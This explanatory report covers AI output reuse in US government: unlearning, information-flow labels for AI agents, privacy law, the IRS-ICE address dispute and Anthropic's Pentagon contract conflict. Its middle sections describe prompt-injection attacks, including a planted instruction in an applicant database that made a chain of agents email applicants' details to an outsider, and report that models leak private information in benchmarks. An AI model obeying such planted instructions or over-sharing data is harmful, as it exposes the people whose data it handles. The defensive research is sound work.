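Any model can learn facts it is taught, so the recovery alone proves little. A better test is whether the model relearns the facts faster than a model that never knew them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made that comparison, using TOFU and the language model Llama 2. After unlearning with three common methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, the model rapidly regained the forgotten answers. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining from scratch. This is good evidence that the adjustments often hide information without fully removing it.

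People can sometimes recover that information without retraining the model. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model may pass the standard tests and still reveal the content when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. The paper also cautions that researchers have often tested their methods under different conditions, so their published scores may not be comparable.

An agency could also bring forgotten material back by accident. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether retraining models that handle both images and text on different but related data revives what they had forgotten. Something similar could happen if an agency made a model forget the victims' messages and then kept training it on the ransomware group's newer mail.

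Supporters of unlearning acknowledge many of these problems. *Position* (2025) calls for more work to make unlearning a practical way to comply with AI regulation, while recognizing alternatives such as differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a model during training. Differential privacy has to be in place beforehand, so it can't help an agency that discovers a violation afterwards.

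TOFU tests whether a model can recall facts, which is only part of the problem with the ransomware classifier. Making the classifier forget account 212 might protect that account's owner, but it would still recognize other people who write like victims, because it learned to do so from all 4,000 accounts together. If the agency had no right to build the classifier, it should delete the whole model.

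### What an agency can take back

The table gives a judgment about the example, based partly on this evidence and partly on how computer systems generally work.

| Derived output | What removes it | What deletion leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Profile or list in the agency's own files | Ordinary deletion, if the agency knows of every copy | Decisions already made from it |
| Score copied into another office's records | Deletion, but only if someone recorded its source | Other records based on the score |
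| List that someone can produce again | Deleting the list and either the messages or access to them | Anything made from earlier runs |
| Classifier trained only on the map | Deleting the classifier and all copies | Its past results |
| Large model given extra training on the map | Returning to a copy saved before that training | Results and models made in between |
| Large model with the messages in its original training data | Retraining without them | Results and models made in between |
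| Something a person has read | Nothing | The person's knowledge |

Even the first row depends on the agency's systems being able to delete what its rules require, and for years MI5's could not. Copies are the harder problem. The NSA can recall an intelligence report because it has a record of who received it and which messages the report drew on. No such record exists for the vetting office's "elevated cyber risk", so a recall notice might never reach the clerk who could correct it.

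The two rows on large models involve very different amounts of effort, and an agency can decide in advance which one it will face. It can return to an earlier version of a model in minutes if it saved a copy before training on the map, but if it mixed the messages with everything else at the start, it may have to choose between retraining and hoping that unlearning works. Keeping sensitive material in small separate models also helps. A specialist told Asia IP that an operator can remove one of them without much effect on the overall system.

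Once a person has read the output, the agency can only control what they do next. It can tell the senior official in request (c) to ignore the list of donors and can keep that official away from decisions about anyone on it, but the official will still remember some of the names.

### Keeping tainted evidence out of court

American courts have long dealt with illegally obtained knowledge, which cannot be returned the way papers can. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers illegally seized a company's papers and photographed them. A judge ordered the originals returned, but prosecutors used what they had learned to subpoena the same papers. The Supreme Court refused to let the government benefit from the illegal seizure in this way. By analogy, if police unlawfully used the profile in request (b) and it led them to the false invoices, a court could exclude the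 invoices as well as the profile.

Excluding evidence from a trial doesn't make witnesses forget it. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran–Contra affair, testified to Congress under a promise that prosecutors would not use the testimony against him. The prosecutors carefully avoided it, but some of their witnesses had heard it. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside North's convictions because the trial judge had not established that the witnesses' evidence was unaffected by the testimony. The ruling protected North, but few judges would have time for such an inquiry in every case where an analyst had once seen an AI-written profile.

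Exclusion also has exceptions, including one for officers acting in good faith, which allowed the evidence in Hasbajrami's case. Another lets prosecutors use evidence that the police would inevitably have found by lawful means. An agency that used an AI system may be tempted to make that argument, because it can rerun the task on lawful data and point out that the same name appears. A judge should be wary of such a rerun, because whoever chose the data and wrote the instruction already knew which name they needed.

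People whose data was not in the original data get less protection because a defendant can generally challenge only a violation of their own rights. If the ransomware classifier flags someone whose messages were not used to build it, that person may have no basis for objecting to how the agency trained it.

Most of the harm in request (c) would never come before a criminal court. A donor might lose a government job or face an unexplained tax audit, and excluding evidence doesn't help someone who is never prosecuted. Section 702's rule for material collected under a defective approval was broader, since it barred officials from almost any use of an American's information without that person's consent. A similar rule for wrongly reused outputs would at least cover the job loss and the audit.

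To ask for exclusion, a defendant has to know where the evidence came from. In Section 702 cases, defendants went without that information for years, even though the government's lawyers could have traced the messages. When the score has been reworded as "elevated cyber risk", a prosecutor acting in good faith might see the phrase in a case file and not realize there was anything to disclose.

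## Labels that travel with an output

A prosecutor who found "elevated cyber risk" in a case file would know there was something to disclose if the phrase still carried a record of its source. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how to keep such records attached. In information-flow control, software labels each piece of data, applies the same label to anything made from that data, and blocks transfers that the label forbids. Several research groups now apply the method to AI agents.

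### How labels combine

The simplest label is a list of people who may read something. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Adding a source can shorten the list of readers but never lengthen it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example.

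Labels can also record how far to trust something. Text from a stranger's email is untrusted, and so is any summary that draws on it. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, put secrecy and trust into one rule. Write *C* for how secret something is and *I* for how trustworthy it is. Data may then flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

*C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*d*) ≤ *I*(*s*).

The destination must have clearance for data at least that secret, and the data must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires.

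An approved AI task also needs a label for purpose. The agent systems described below mostly track readers, sources and trust, so adding purposes is an extension of their method. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may read *x*, and *P*(*x*) the set of purposes for which they may use it. Anything *z* made from *x* and *y* gets only the readers and purposes that both inputs allow:

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*) and *P*(*z*) = *P*(*x*) ∩ *P*(*y*).

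The software lets recipient *r* have *x* for purpose *p* only if *r* is in *R*(*x*) and *p* is in *P*(*x*).

### The ransomware map with labels

Suppose the approval states the two narrow purposes proposed earlier: disrupting the group's attacks and warning its victims. The software can treat the approval's terms as one more input, so that their limits also apply to the map.

| Data | Who may read it | What they may use it for |
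|---|---|---|
| Intercepted messages | Mapping team, cybersecurity staff, other analysts | Any foreign intelligence purpose |
| Terms of the approval | Mapping team, cybersecurity staff | Disrupting the group, warning victims |
| Map, made from the two above | Mapping team, cybersecurity staff | Disrupting the group, warning victims |
| Public donation records | Anyone | Anything |
| Donor list, made from the map and the donation records | Mapping team, cybersecurity staff | Disrupting the group, warning victims |

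Request (a) passes because the cybersecurity staff are permitted readers and warning victims is a permitted purpose. If the staff want to give a clinic's name to a regional response center, the software blocks the transfer until someone adds the center as a reader. Request (b) fails because the police are not permitted readers and investigating fraud is not a permitted purpose.

The method works best on request (c). The donation records are public, but the donor list inherits every restriction on the map, so the senior official can't open it. It was unclear whether compiling such a list without sending it anywhere would break the minimization rules. If the software checks the purpose whenever someone opens the map, the clerk can't start the matching.

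A release step is an authorized action that removes or relaxes a label, and the scheme depends on who may take one. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a person approve one action at a time rather than lower the secrecy of data for all later uses, because whether a disclosure is appropriate usually depends on the situation. A release from the map could likewise cover one profile, one recipient and one purpose, without changing the map's label.

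A sensible rule would let an agency lawyer add a reader, but only the authority that approved the task could add a purpose. The lawyer could then release a clinic's name to the response center in request (a), while the police in request (b) and the official in request (c) would have to apply in writing to the approving authority.

### Why purpose is harder to check than identity

The software can check who the official is from the login, but it has no similar record of the official's purpose. Two employees can open the profile of account 212 with the same click, one to warn its owner and the other out of curiosity about her politics.

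Purpose-based access control deals with this by attaching a list of allowed purposes to each piece of data and checking the user's declared purpose against it. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) divides enforcement into checking whether the user may take this action on this data for the declared purpose and checking whether the purpose can be achieved. It also identifies a serious weakness in most systems, which treat a purpose as only a name. If "warn victims" is on the list, the software would accept it from someone compiling a list of donors. The FBI's old menu of stock reasons had much the same defect.

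In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, the report that preceded their 2012 paper, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) define an action as serving a purpose if it belongs to a plan made for that purpose. They represent planning with a modified Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance of each result, and a score for how well the result serves the purpose.

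In simplified form, let *Q*ₚ(*s*, *a*) be the score that someone pursuing purpose *p* can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and making the best choices from then on. The action fits the purpose only if

*Q*ₚ(*s*, *a*) ≥ *Q*ₚ(*s*, *b*) for every other available action *b*.

This condition alone would accept pointless actions that neither help nor hurt, so the model also excludes redundant ones.

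Suppose the score is the number of victims warned. Opening a profile that mentions a ransom negotiation raises the expected score, because its owner is probably a victim. Comparing the 300 accounts with donation records doesn't change the score, so it is redundant. An auditor who found the comparison in the log could object even if the employee had declared "warn victims" beforehand.

The log is much weaker evidence of innocence. An employee who reads only victims' profiles might be warning the victims, collecting gossip about them, or both, and the log would look the same. Someone also has to write down the situations and scores for each purpose, which is a lot of work for a purpose as loose as "disrupt the group". Honest people don't always follow the best plan, so an employee who opens files in a muddled order could look more suspicious than one who snoops methodically. The method seems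 better suited to choosing which cases an auditor should examine than to blocking people automatically, and Tschantz and colleagues offer an algorithm for auditing.

### Whether models respect the context themselves

A much simpler approach would be to tell the AI system what the map is for and rely on it to refuse any other use. Researchers test this ability using contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. It holds that privacy depends on whether information flows as people expect in the setting where it was shared. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share a diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

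The results don't support relying on the model alone. *IDP-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models leaked private information in more than 25% of interactions in PrivacyLens, a 2024 test. The models also often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering questions about it. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) cites a 2025 study of the same gap between what models judge to be appropriate and what they do.

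The models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so the 25% figure is now mainly of historical interest, but the problem remains. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reviews later work and reports that larger models and deeper reasoning did not solve it for agents that work from a company's documents. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary computer applications and must share some facts while withholding others. It traces leaks to agents sharing more than the task needs. For example, an assistant asked to tell a clinic about an attack might attach the clinic's whole profile.

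*Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to treat sensitive facts as shareable after seeing other agents disclose such facts. An agency that used a team of agents on the map could therefore have more leaks than tests of a single agent would suggest.

*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) has the setup closest to repurposing. It studies conversations in which one model tries to get private information from another. In some of them, the asking model's role would justify receiving the information in another setting but not in this one, and the study counts withholding as the right response. The police in request (b) are in this position, because they are entitled to a great deal of evidence about fraud but not to this map.

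*Privacy Conductor* notes that models trained to reason about context make fewer inappropriate disclosures, but the decision still rests with the model. It argues for enforcing the limits outside the model. An approving authority also needs that outside enforcement if it is to rely on the limits.

### Agents that carry labels

The systems that enforce limits outside the model were developed for a different problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. An email might contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the agent might obey.

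*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) separates planning from reading. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to fulfill it. A second model, which can't take any actions, reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before every action. Because the first model never receives the untrusted material, instructions hidden there can't add steps to the program, though they can still corrupt a value.

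Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving office work, chat, banking and travel, with attacks planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, got much less favorable results on AgentDojo's 21 chat tasks. With four recent models, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of the tasks without its data policies and only 4 to 6 with them. They compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, which makes an agent write code that must pass an automatic check before it runs. The chat tasks are also unusually hard for CaMeL, which fixes its program in advance. Costa and colleagues classified 43% of them as tasks in which the agent must see some data before it can decide what to do.

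Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to be more flexible. It keeps a running label for everything the model has seen. When an email or web page would make that label more restrictive, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable along unread, query an isolated second model about it, or open it, which tightens the limits on what the model may do next. FIDES checks the labels before each action.

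In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks, averaged across AgentDojo's four settings. Adding label checks to that agent cut the figure to 42%. FIDES completed 61% without the checks and 50% with them. In the same tests, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against any agent with the checks on.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a paper by the developers of a rival system, objects that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, which an attacker can confuse. This claim is hard to reconcile with the design Costa and colleagues describe, in which a policy engine makes the check, though the model chooses which variables to open.

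An agency would also need the label to stay attached to the map in storage, since requests for the map might arrive months after the task. Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that keep results between requests. SPA writes a complete plan, checks every flow in it before anything runs, and stores each result with its label. A later plan has access to a description of the stored result but not its contents, and when the plan retrieves the result, the original label comes with it.

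| System | Tasks | Completed without label checks | Completed with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 21 chat tasks | 13–17 | 4–6 |
| ELBA | 21 chat tasks | 14–18 | 8–10 |
| FIDES | 97 AgentDojo tasks | 61% | 50% |
| SPA | 97 AgentDojo tasks | 53% | 29% |
| SPA | The same tasks, split into several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |

The table is a poor guide to which system is best, because the models and policies differ. SPA, for instance, ran on a small model. But the checks substantially reduce performance in every row. With the checks on, about 53% of SPA's single-request runs never started, typically because the plan would have used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data.

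### The 2026 successors

Kolluri and colleagues tried to reduce the burden with PRUDENTIA, which they built on FIDES. PRUDENTIA gives the model the labels and rules in advance so it can plan around them. It can also ask a person to approve one action or vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten chores, the person can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%. People also answer more reliably when they are asked less often, since those who see too many approval prompts start clicking through them. The same could easily happen to a lawyer who had to approve 300 releases from the map.

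Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL with checks on the order of events. Their system, CaMeLoT, maps every path the agent's program could take and tests each one before anything runs. In one of their examples, the agent may not cut a computer off from the network unless the incident response team has approved. An agency could similarly require someone to record a release before any profile reaches the police. Of these systems, CaMeLoT comes closest to Tschantz, Datta and Wing's idea of purpose, because it examines a written plan, which a human official seldom provides. It can show that a plan to warn victims includes a comparison with donation records, but not why somebody wanted the plan.

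Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another, as when the assistant in the earlier example passes the 300 accounts to a second agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of some job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database, and the coordinating agent passed it along inside the summary. The last agent treated the whole message as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

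Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels on the data. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The two strongest models lost only 13.4 and 0.85 points. This suggests that the loss will shrink as models improve, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any data policies. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, CaMeL failed about two-thirds of the tasks it could otherwise complete when the policies were switched on, even with recent models. A better model writes better programs, but the policies should still block any forbidden transfer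 those programs attempt.

### When the user is the problem

The developers built these systems mainly to stop malicious instructions and data leaks, so using them to stop an official from repurposing a result extends their original purpose. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user is trustworthy, and so do Girrens and Wang, but in request (c) the user is the senior official.

This assumption affects PRUDENTIA's rules, which let an agent send data out if every recipient is a permitted reader or if the decision to send it came from a trusted source, which includes the user. If the official told the agent to email the donor list to a campaign office, the agent could do so even though nobody there was a permitted reader. Costa and colleagues justify such rules on the grounds that a disclosure someone orders in a trusted setting "can be assumed to be intentional". That makes sense for an employee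 forwarding their own files, but in request (c) the approval is meant to restrain what the official intends. An agency would therefore have to check that every recipient is a permitted reader, whoever gave the order.

SPA would help here because it treats the user's own screen as a destination with its own limits and replaces anything the user may not see with a redaction mark. But none of these tests involved an authorized user trying to reuse a result for a new purpose, so they don't show how often labels would prevent it. The measured drawbacks also come largely from rules about untrusted text, and those of rules about readers and purposes could be larger or smaller.

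### Labels that pile up

Suppose a weekly briefing draws on the ransomware map, which the mapping team and cybersecurity staff may read. It also uses a threat report for cybersecurity staff and regional analysts, and a budget note for regional analysts and the director. No one is on all three lists, so no one, including the briefing's author, may read it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this buildup of labels "label explosion." Language models make it worse because they mix all their input, and software can't easily tell which source influenced which sentence. The cautious choice is to give every sentence the restrictions of every source. Staff would then need approval to release routine work, and the approvers would probably soon stop reading the requests.

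The paper suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. Labeling smaller units also helps, since a separate label on each paragraph of the briefing would leave most of it readable. But *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) still lists principled rules for relaxing labels safely as an open problem.

FIDES allows a policy to relax the limits on a yes-or-no answer, because an attacker can't fit much of an instruction into one bit. That would be dangerous here, because a single answer about whether the owner of account 212 donated to a particular campaign may be enough to harm her, and three hundred such answers make up the whole donor list. An agency could relax the limits for questions about the group but not for questions about individual Americans.

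### Ways around the labels

An employee can read a profile on the screen and type its contents into an email, and the new text has no label. Software can catch some of this. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* gives its checker every record that might have contributed to an outgoing message, so the checker can look for paraphrases, selective deletions and coded references. That works when an agent sends the message through a channel the system controls, but not if the employee uses a phone.

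An agent's actions can also leak information, even when there is no text to check. If an agent sends warnings to 40 clinics, anyone who can see the list of outgoing messages learns which clinics are on the map. Costa and colleagues deliberately exclude such indirect flows from their guarantee because blocking them all would forbid too many ordinary actions. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter, which their system uses, also misses some of these flows.

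Copies pose a similar problem because the clerk's spreadsheet of 300 accounts keeps its label only if the spreadsheet program stores it and every later program enforces it. The agency could prohibit exports and let staff work with the map only inside the labeled system, though this would be less convenient. A receiving office would need compatible software before it could receive anything, which would be difficult for a small police department.

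An administrator can allow a forbidden transfer by changing the policies, without evading the labels. Girrens and Wang assume that whoever installs the system has set the policies correctly, and they warn that a mistaken policy can let unsafe transfers through. If an administrator deliberately adds the official to the map's readers and "campaign research" to its purposes, the software will deliver the donor list and record the transfer as permitted. The approving authority could guard against this by holding the policy file itself, requiring a second signature for changes, and keeping the log where the agency can't edit it. Policy changes should be rare enough for an auditor to read every one, which avoids the sampling problem auditors face with searches.

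Users can also lie about their purpose. If the official declares "warn victims", the reader check still blocks the request, because the official is not on the list. But a member of the cybersecurity staff who wants to do the official a favor could make the same declaration and pass both checks. An auditor could later compare the declaration with what the employee did next, and matching the output against donation records inside the system would stand out. The log would not show matching done at home from a handwritten copy.

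## Existing limits on reuse in government AI: statutes, agency rules and contracts

Labels can enforce only the limits someone has set. An American agency that wants to use an AI output for a new purpose has to consider laws on personal records, White House instructions on AI, and sometimes the terms of its software contract. Congress wrote the strictest of these rules in the 1970s, and they cover an AI output only if it is the kind of record the law describes.

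### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 governs how federal agencies store, use and disclose records about citizens and permanent residents. Stuessy (2023), in *The Privacy Act of 1974*, describes it as a step towards protecting information based on its content rather than its paper or electronic format, which suggests the Act could also cover AI outputs. An agency needs a person's written consent to disclose their record unless one of 12 exceptions applies, according to the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*.

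The exception closest to purpose limitation is for "routine use." According to a brief from the data users' association APDU (2026), this means disclosing a record outside the agency for a purpose compatible with the original reason for collecting it. The agency must also have announced such disclosures in a public notice. The D.C. Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington, applied both conditions when it let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) send an inspector general's report to the Defense Department.

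"Outside the agency" usually means outside the whole cabinet department. The FBI can therefore pass a record to another part of the Justice Department if the recipient needs it for their job, and nobody has to compare the new purpose with the old one. APDU also warns that records can lose their protection once they leave the agency.

How staff use the ransomware map determines whether the Privacy Act's disclosure rule covers it. The rule protects only records in a "system of records". The law firm KKC (2025) cites a 1996 decision under which an agency has such a system only if it actually retrieves records by name or another personal identifier, not if it merely could. An agency whose staff look up account 212 probably has one. If staff only ask an AI assistant for everyone who seems to be bargaining over a ransom, the agency could argue that it retrieves nothing by identifier. If that argument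 succeeded, searching by meaning would leave much the same gap in the act as it does in the rules on US person queries.

If the rule applies, the cybersecurity staff in request (a) can use the map because they need it for their work. The police in request (b) might rely on a published routine use for reporting crimes. They could also use a law enforcement exception, but the head of their agency would have to ask in writing for a particular part of the record. A request for "anything similar in the other 299 profiles" does not fit that requirement well.

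The act restricts request (c) more strictly. With few exceptions, an agency may not keep a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, and a list of Americans selected by their political donations is such a record. The rule applies even if the list never leaves the office. One exception covers authorized law enforcement, so the official might describe the list as part of an investigation into illegal foreign donations.

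The routine use exception is weak mainly because each agency writes its own list of routine uses. An agency can add a use by publishing a notice and waiting 30 days for comments. The new use must still be compatible with the original purpose, but the agency is the first to judge whether it is, and the people affected can challenge that judgment only if they find out about it.

### White House and Pentagon rules on AI

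The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the general rules for federal agencies' use of AI. In April 2025, the White House released two new OMB memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it, and promised to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" (White House, 2025).

M-25-21 imposes extra duties on "high-impact" AI. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety. Whether AI is high-impact therefore depends on how people use its output, so reuse can change the classification. For example, a civilian agency might use AI to score accounts so that staff know which victims to warn first. That use might not be high-impact, but it would become high-impact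 if another office started refusing people jobs because of their scores.

The agency would then have to test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that the agency must give affected people a remedy or appeal, and must pause or stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the requirements. These rules help protect against bad decisions, but they don't require the new use to match the purpose of the original approval, so an agency can repurpose an output as long as it meets the requirements again.

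The agency may also be able to avoid the requirements, because its own chief AI officer can waive them, though the agency must publish the waiver and report it to OMB, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but the inventory depends on staff knowing what to report. The clerk who recorded a score of 87 as "elevated cyber risk" would have no reason to report an AI use.

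M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, where an agency would probably keep the ransomware map. The military has moved towards fewer limits since January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include a term allowing "any lawful use". Under that term, the only limits on what staff do with an output are those in existing law, and the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually be the first to interpret them.

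President Trump had already pushed civilian agencies in a similar direction. In Executive Order 14243, signed on 20 March 2025, he directed agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records and to remove rules that hindered sharing between agencies. The order's stated aim was to find waste, fraud and abuse. An executive order can't override a statute, and this one applied only as far as the law allowed. In practice, it removed the internal policies that had often been stricter than the law.

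| Rule | Limit on reuse | Who can relax it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act | Disclosure outside the department must fit the original purpose or another exception | The agency, by announcing a new routine use, or the person, by consenting | The agency, and the person concerned by suing |
| M-25-21 | More testing and oversight if the output decides things about people | The agency's chief AI officer | The agency, which reports waivers to OMB |
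| January 2026 Pentagon order | None beyond existing law | The defense secretary | The Pentagon |
| Executive Order 14243 | None, since it removes barriers | The president | Agency heads |

Nobody listed in the last column is both independent of the agency and sure to hear about a violation. Section 702 oversight, despite its failures, included reviewers from outside the FBI who reported to a court.

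### Taxpayer addresses for immigration enforcement

The tax code contains a much more detailed limit on reuse, and since 2025 the government has put it under heavy pressure. Section 6103 makes tax information confidential, with listed exceptions. One exception lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give certain information to officials investigating crimes unrelated to tax. They must request it in writing and include the taxpayer's name and address. Only employees "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive the information, and they may use it only for that investigation.

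In April 2025 the IRS agreed to supply addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under this exception. The agreement changed the position in the IRS's own manual, which had stated that requests seeking only an address "do not comply" with the statute, according to Parker Tax Publishing. On paper, the agreement still kept the safeguards, and the IRS promised to check each request for completeness.

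That summer ICE sent a file of about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS disclosed addresses for 47,289 of them, and for 42,695 of those it compared only the name and taxpayer number with its own records, not the address ICE had supplied. The address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a zip code, so an entry reading "Unknown Address" could get through if it included such a number.

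All of the roughly 47,000 results went to one ICE employee, who is unlikely to have been directly engaged in investigating 47,000 people. The government argued that an employee whose investigation begins with a broad look at an agency's data can still meet the statute's test.

In February 2026 the IRS admitted that some of ICE's requests had lacked a proper address, and estimated that this affected less than 5% of the disclosures, or fewer than about 2,400 people. The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing* reports that Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the district judge in Washington, put the number of violations at approximately 42,695. The figures differ because the IRS counted visibly defective addresses, while the judge counted every disclosure the IRS had made without checking the address. The judge's count better measures whether the safeguard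 worked, because the safeguard fails whenever the IRS skips the check, even if the address happens to be right.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | District court in Washington | Stopped the IRS from sharing addresses except in strict compliance with the statute |
| 5 February 2026 | District court in Massachusetts | Barred ICE and DHS from viewing, copying, using or relying on the addresses |
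| 24 February 2026 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to block the agreement itself |
| 8 September 2026 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the November order against the IRS |

The two appeals rulings can look contradictory because they examined different things. In February the judges considered the agreement only as written. They found it "crystal clear" that the statute allows the IRS to disclose an address in answer to a proper request, and rejected an argument that Congress never meant the exception for getting addresses in bulk. In September a panel of the same court examined what the IRS had actually done. It found that the procedure probably broke the law because ICE didn't have to supply an address and because the results could go to people outside the investigation. Public Citizen, which is suing in a related case, says ICE could also leave out who was responsible for the investigation and why the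 information was relevant. Similarly, the surveillance court found the FBI's search rules mostly acceptable as written, but problems emerged when the searches themselves were reviewed.

In the September opinion, the judges called one of the government's arguments "weak sauce" and warned that staff who willfully disclose tax information face "steep civil and criminal consequences", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. They called the complaint that the order would hinder law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

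In a separate appeal against the Massachusetts order, the government argues that the law authorizes the arrangement and that the community groups suing have no standing, according to Shaw's *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that at a hearing on 7 October, judges of the First Circuit, the appeals court for that region, repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it reach nearly anyone's tax returns. The judges do not appear to have ruled since.

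Courts have enforced the statute so far, though both orders are preliminary. It gave stronger protection than an internal policy would have, because neither the IRS nor the president could waive it. But the first order came months after ICE had received the addresses, and it bound only the IRS because the groups that brought the case had not sued ICE. For more than two months, the IRS couldn't send new addresses, but no court had ordered ICE to stop using the ones it had. A second lawsuit in another state led to that order, which can't reverse any home visits agents had already made.

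The addresses were at least easy to recognize as tax data. If ICE had entered them into an AI system that scored people for enforcement, officials in a third agency could have received the scores without knowing that a court had barred anyone from relying on the addresses used to produce them.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

An agency's supplier can also try to limit reuse through its contract. The best-known attempt is by Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. U.S. intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, later through Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

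The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute in detail. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If he did not, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use emergency production powers to compel it to provide the model without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

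Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, a senior Pentagon official sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### What the two courts decided

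The Pentagon relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it 2–1 on 25 September. The most detailed account of that opinion is Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report from a small news site.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
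|---|---|---|
| Law used | A 2010 defense procurement law | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Who counts as a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Made no difference to the outcome |
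| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The different definitions explain much of the split, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin relied on what officials wrote at the time, including Hegseth's post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". The D.C. Circuit agreed that the company's advocacy was protected speech but found that it hadn't caused the exclusion. The advocacy and the government's other reasons may well both have contributed.

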